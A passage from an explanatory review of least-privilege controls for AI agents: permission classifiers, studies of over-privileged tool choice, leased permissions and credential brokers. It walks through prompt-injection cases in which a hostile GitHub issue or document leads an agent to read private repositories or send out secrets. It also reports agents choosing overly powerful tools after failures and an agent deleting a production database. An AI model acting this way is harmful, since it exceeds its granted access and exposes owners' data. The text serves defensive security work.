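|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given an unnecessary permission | 33% | 42% | 23% |
| Tasks denied a necessary permission | 43% | 11% | 21% |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security because it granted fewer unnecessary permissions, and those it did grant were less dangerous. The model is tiny by current standards and took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics processor.

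To measure the whole design, Noyan assigned 3 points to each high-risk permission, 2 to each medium-risk permission, and 1 to each low-risk permission. An agent with all 15 permissions has 31 points. The department ceiling alone removed 27.9% of these points on average, and adding the classifier raised the average reduction to 84.4%.

The second figure somewhat overstates the design's benefit. Few companies would give every agent every permission, so the department ceiling is a fairer baseline, and the classifier removed 78.3% of the points that the ceiling left. The measure also counts the removal of a necessary permission as a success, so a system that refused everything would score 100%. Under the full design, 23 of the 100 test tasks lacked at least one permission they needed. Noyan had decided beforehand that a system fit for enforcement should wrongly restrict fewer than 10% of tasks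 and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning roughly that nine in ten of its grants are correct. No configuration met both conditions. The closest used a fixed list of approved recipients to decide when an agent could email outsiders, and it still wrongly restricted 18% of tasks.

The rules against combining certain permissions made no difference while the classifier was working, because it never granted a forbidden combination. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules took away 11.5% to 13.6% of the points in three departments' ceilings, but they also blocked 6% of legitimate tasks in engineering, 22% in security and 31% in data and analytics. For example, every department's ceiling included reading uploaded files, so a rule against combining uploads with web requests removed web requests even from tasks that used no uploads. Noyan suggests blocking one permission of a forbidden pair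 only after an agent has used the other. That should allow nearly all of these tasks, but it is untested, and none of the experiments ran an actual agent.

### When the chosen permissions are wrong

One objection is that this design moves the problem from the agent to the classifier, which is also a language model. Noyan concedes that an attacker who can influence the task's description can get the classifier to grant too much access.

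The classifier reads the task before the agent starts, so nothing the agent reads later can change the result. In the attack on the GitHub account, it would have read only the user's request to look at the open issues, and could have left out access to private repositories. This defence doesn't work when the task itself includes a stranger's words, as it does when a company has an agent start automatically on every new support ticket. Fixing the permissions in advance for each kind of ticket would be safer. Zhou and Zhang describe a related system, Conseca, which derives its policies only from context that its operators have designated as trusted.

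Noyan also replies that the department ceilings and forbidden combinations don't depend on the task's wording, so they still hold if someone deceives the classifier. That is true, but by Noyan's measurements they remove far fewer permissions than the classifier does, so an attacker who deceived it could still use most of the department's permissions. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so nobody knows how often an attack would succeed. Noyan lists tests with hostile task descriptions as future work.

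Noyan has a stronger answer to the worry that a small model can't supervise a much more capable one. The classifier only has to match a short description to a list of permissions, and that doesn't get harder as the agent improves.

Fixed rules can also remove permissions that a task needs. Noyan first tested the rules that forbid combining database access with outside email or web requests, with no exceptions for departments whose work requires the combination. The rules changed the permissions of seven test tasks, and in six of those they removed something the task needed.

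Wrong refusals can become a security problem if people respond by approving everything. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite Anthropic's finding that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. If almost a quarter of tasks led to another prompt, many users would probably approve those by habit too. To find out which of its own tasks the classifier gets wrong, a company could first run it in what Noyan calls observe-only mode, which logs decisions without blocking anything.

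### Agents that choose stronger tools than they need

Even a good set of permissions may include several ways to do the same thing. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested which ones agents choose. Each of their 544 simulated scenarios has a task and six tools, any of which can complete it. Three are ordinary, and three have more power than the task requires. In one scenario, the agent must record an employee's new manager, either through the normal personnel system or by writing directly to the database, which bypasses the usual checks.

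The first call to each ordinary tool failed with a temporary error, such as a lost connection. The agent had five turns, in which it could try again, switch tools or stop. Yang and colleagues counted a choice as over-privileged if the agent used a powerful tool before it had tried all three ordinary ones. Two AI models and human reviewers checked that the ordinary tools were sufficient, so an agent never had a good reason to turn to a powerful tool first.

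Six of the eleven models made such a choice in more than 30% of scenarios. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. The choice became much more common after ordinary tools failed. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool immediately in 5 scenarios, in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed.

Training a model to refuse harmful requests didn't reliably reduce over-privileged tool choices. It cut one model's score on a test of harmful behaviour from 41.9% to 6.7%, but the same model's rate of over-privileged choices rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Training aimed specifically at choosing weaker tools worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices to 27%.

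The 30% figure describes agents whose ordinary tools have just failed, which is common but not the usual case. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, ran the same scenarios on eight models. When no tools failed, two small models used a powerful tool in 8.1% and 6.1% of scenarios. When tools failed, they made over-privileged choices in 56.6% and 63.4%.

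The main purpose of this second study was to find out whether labels help. The researchers added a note to each tool's description with its type of access and a cost from 1 to 10. They also tried an instruction to use the least powerful tool and to retry before choosing a stronger one. These are the results for the largest Qwen model:

| What the model was given | Used a powerful tool too early | Used one at any point | Finished without one |
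|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 38.4% | 77.2% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 73.0% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 53.5% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

Labels alone halved the early choices, but mostly because the model tried every ordinary tool once before using a powerful one. The original measure stops counting early choices once every ordinary tool has been tried, even though a second call to any of them would have succeeded. Labels with unrelated information, such as response times, didn't reduce early choices in any model.

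Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed only 19.9% of scenarios without extra help, because it usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported the errors to the user. This caution lowered its completion rate, but reporting the errors is often the better outcome when an agent has access to a production database.

Parkinson and colleagues recommend using labels in addition to enforcement. Even with both labels and the instruction, the Qwen model used a powerful tool in 39.3% of scenarios. A credential that didn't cover those tools would have prevented every such use.

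### Elastic least privilege

The same lead author's proposal for "elastic" least privilege gives an agent a small baseline of permissions and lets it request more within limits it can't ignore. The agent's owner defines an envelope, the most the agent may ever request. The company's security staff set a ceiling of actions and combinations that nobody may approve during a task. Within these limits, each permission beyond the baseline uses a visible amount of a budget that slowly refills.

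The agent doesn't buy permissions outright but leases them. In the paper's example, it can lease read access for up to 60 minutes and write access for up to 20. It can return either one early to save money, and the credential issuer withdraws all leased permissions if the budget runs out. The cost per minute depends on how powerful the permissions are and on how close the session is to a forbidden combination:

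```
cost per minute = closeness × total weight of leased permissions
closeness       = 1 / (1 − share of the forbidden combination present)
```

Reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administration 9. The forbidden combination, which comes from Willison, is untrusted text, sensitive data and a way to send data out. Suppose an agent has read public issues, which count as untrusted text. It now has one of the three elements, so closeness is 1.5, and permission to read a public repository's code uses 1 × 1.5, or 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write there adds a way to send data out, which raises closeness to 3. The two permissions together then use (1 + 3) × 3, or 12 units a minute. Repeated requests use extra units.

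An agent that fixes a build has a reason to start with read access and request write access only after it finds the problem. In the paper's simulation, this approach cost 93 units, and the agent had write access for six minutes. Leasing both permissions for 20 minutes from the start would have cost 240 units.

The paper also simulates the GitHub attack. After reading a hostile issue, the agent leases read access to one private repository a minute. The ceiling blocks it from opening a public pull request, because the session would then have all three parts of the forbidden combination. The block remains after the leases end, since the private files may still be in the model's context. The remaining budget doesn't cover a ninth repository, so the owner gets a request to approve 22 private repositories for a task meant to summarize issues. Soon afterwards, the budget runs out and the issuer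 withdraws access to the first eight.

The ceiling prevented the leak, while the budget only limited how long the agent could read private code. Parkinson and colleagues prove that if each leased permission's weight is multiplied by the minutes the agent holds it, the total over any period can't exceed the starting budget plus refills and any credit the owner approves. With the example's full budget of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute, the limit for an hour is 900, enough for five write permissions for the whole hour. They acknowledge that this limits exposure but not harm, because a disclosure takes only seconds.

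The guarantees hold even if the model ignores costs or a model that gives advice is wrong. But they require that every route to a service go through the issuer and that someone label permissions correctly. If a tool that can send email has no label for sending data out, the ceiling won't stop a leak. The ceiling also blocks legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public repository, unless the owner approves an exception or a trusted process cleans the material first.

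Nobody has built the system yet, and the simulation used made-up settings. It is unclear whether agents would respond sensibly to prices, and the results of the study of labels are only modestly encouraging.

### Credential brokers

However narrow a credential is, an agent that can read it can also leak it. DataRobot's *Credentials should never reach the model* describes a prompt injection in which a document tells an agent to read its environment and post the contents to an outside address. A credential broker prevents this by keeping the secret away from the agent. It is a program between the agent and the services it uses, and it handles a request in four steps:

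1. The agent sends its request to the broker without the secret. Some brokers have it include a placeholder, as TRM Labs, a blockchain analysis company, does.
2. The broker identifies the agent and checks whether it may make this request.
3. The broker fetches the real secret from a protected store, adds it to the request and forwards it.
4. The service checks the secret as usual. The broker passes the answer back to the agent.

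An example by ZenML, which makes software for running AI systems, uses a small proxy in a separate container. The agent can request pages from an internal wiki, but only the proxy has the wiki's token. Infisical, which also makes a credential broker, says in *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained* that Anthropic, Vercel, Cloudflare and LangChain all offer or use something similar.

A broker prevents an intruder from copying the secret and using it later from another machine. A broker would have kept the Railway token from the agent that deleted PocketOS's database, provided that nobody had left another copy in a file.

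It doesn't prevent an agent from misusing the requests it is allowed to make. If a broker had added the user's token to every request for GitHub, the attack through the hostile issue would have worked exactly as before. The second step therefore matters as much as the third. For the task of summarizing issues, the broker's rule could be:

```
agent:    issue-summary
secret:   github-token
allow:    GET api.github.com/repos/example-co/web/issues
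expires:  30 minutes after the task starts
```

With this rule, the broker would block requests to read private repositories or open pull requests, even if the token allowed both. A broker can thus limit access when the issuer offers no narrower credential, as in Crane's case. But its rules have to describe the service's requests correctly, and a mistake like the one in the faulty SSH wrapper would let other requests through.

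Some designs tie approval to a single action. In SUDP, which Zhou and Zhang describe, the user approves a standardized description of an operation, and the program that holds the secret carries out only the operation that matches that description. An agent can't use approval for one pull request as permission for another, although a user could still approve a bad one.

The broker can instead give the agent a temporary credential. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026), a draft proposal for an internet specification, describes short-lived, narrow credentials that stand in for the real ones. agentgateway (2026), a project that makes a proxy for agents, prefers adding the secret in the proxy, because even a temporary credential is a reusable secret in the agent's memory. The SANS Institute, a security training organization, describes a version in which the temporary credential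 is bound to a cryptographic key and expires within seconds or minutes.

A broker that holds a company's secrets is an attractive target. The SANS design splits it into one part that approves requests and another that issues credentials only for signed approvals. An intruder in the issuing part can't approve requests. An intruder who controlled the approving part would get no credentials directly but could presumably still have it approve hostile requests, so the split helps most against theft of the stored secrets.

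### Ending access with the task

When an agent works through a broker, an administrator or program can end the agent's access by deleting the rule that allows it. If the agent holds its own token, that token can stay valid after the task ends. GitHub, for example, can issue tokens limited to named repositories and permissions, but these last an hour unless someone revokes them.

Work that an agent has started can continue after the agent loses access. Zhou and Zhang give the examples of a helper that keeps working after its parent agent has changed plans and stored results that remain after the agent is no longer allowed to read their source.

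An agent's permissions can also change before a delayed action is carried out. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) describes a trading agent that queues an order while it has permission to do so. Before another program sends the order, market conditions change and the system lowers the agent's trading limit. The sending program may still treat the order as approved.

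Shajari solves this by numbering each version of the agent's permissions. The order carries number 41, and lowering the limit changes the current number to 42. The program that finally sends the order compares the two numbers, refuses the order because its number is out of date, and requires a new authorization. This worked in tests with a simulated broker, but every program that can carry out a delayed action has to make the comparison.
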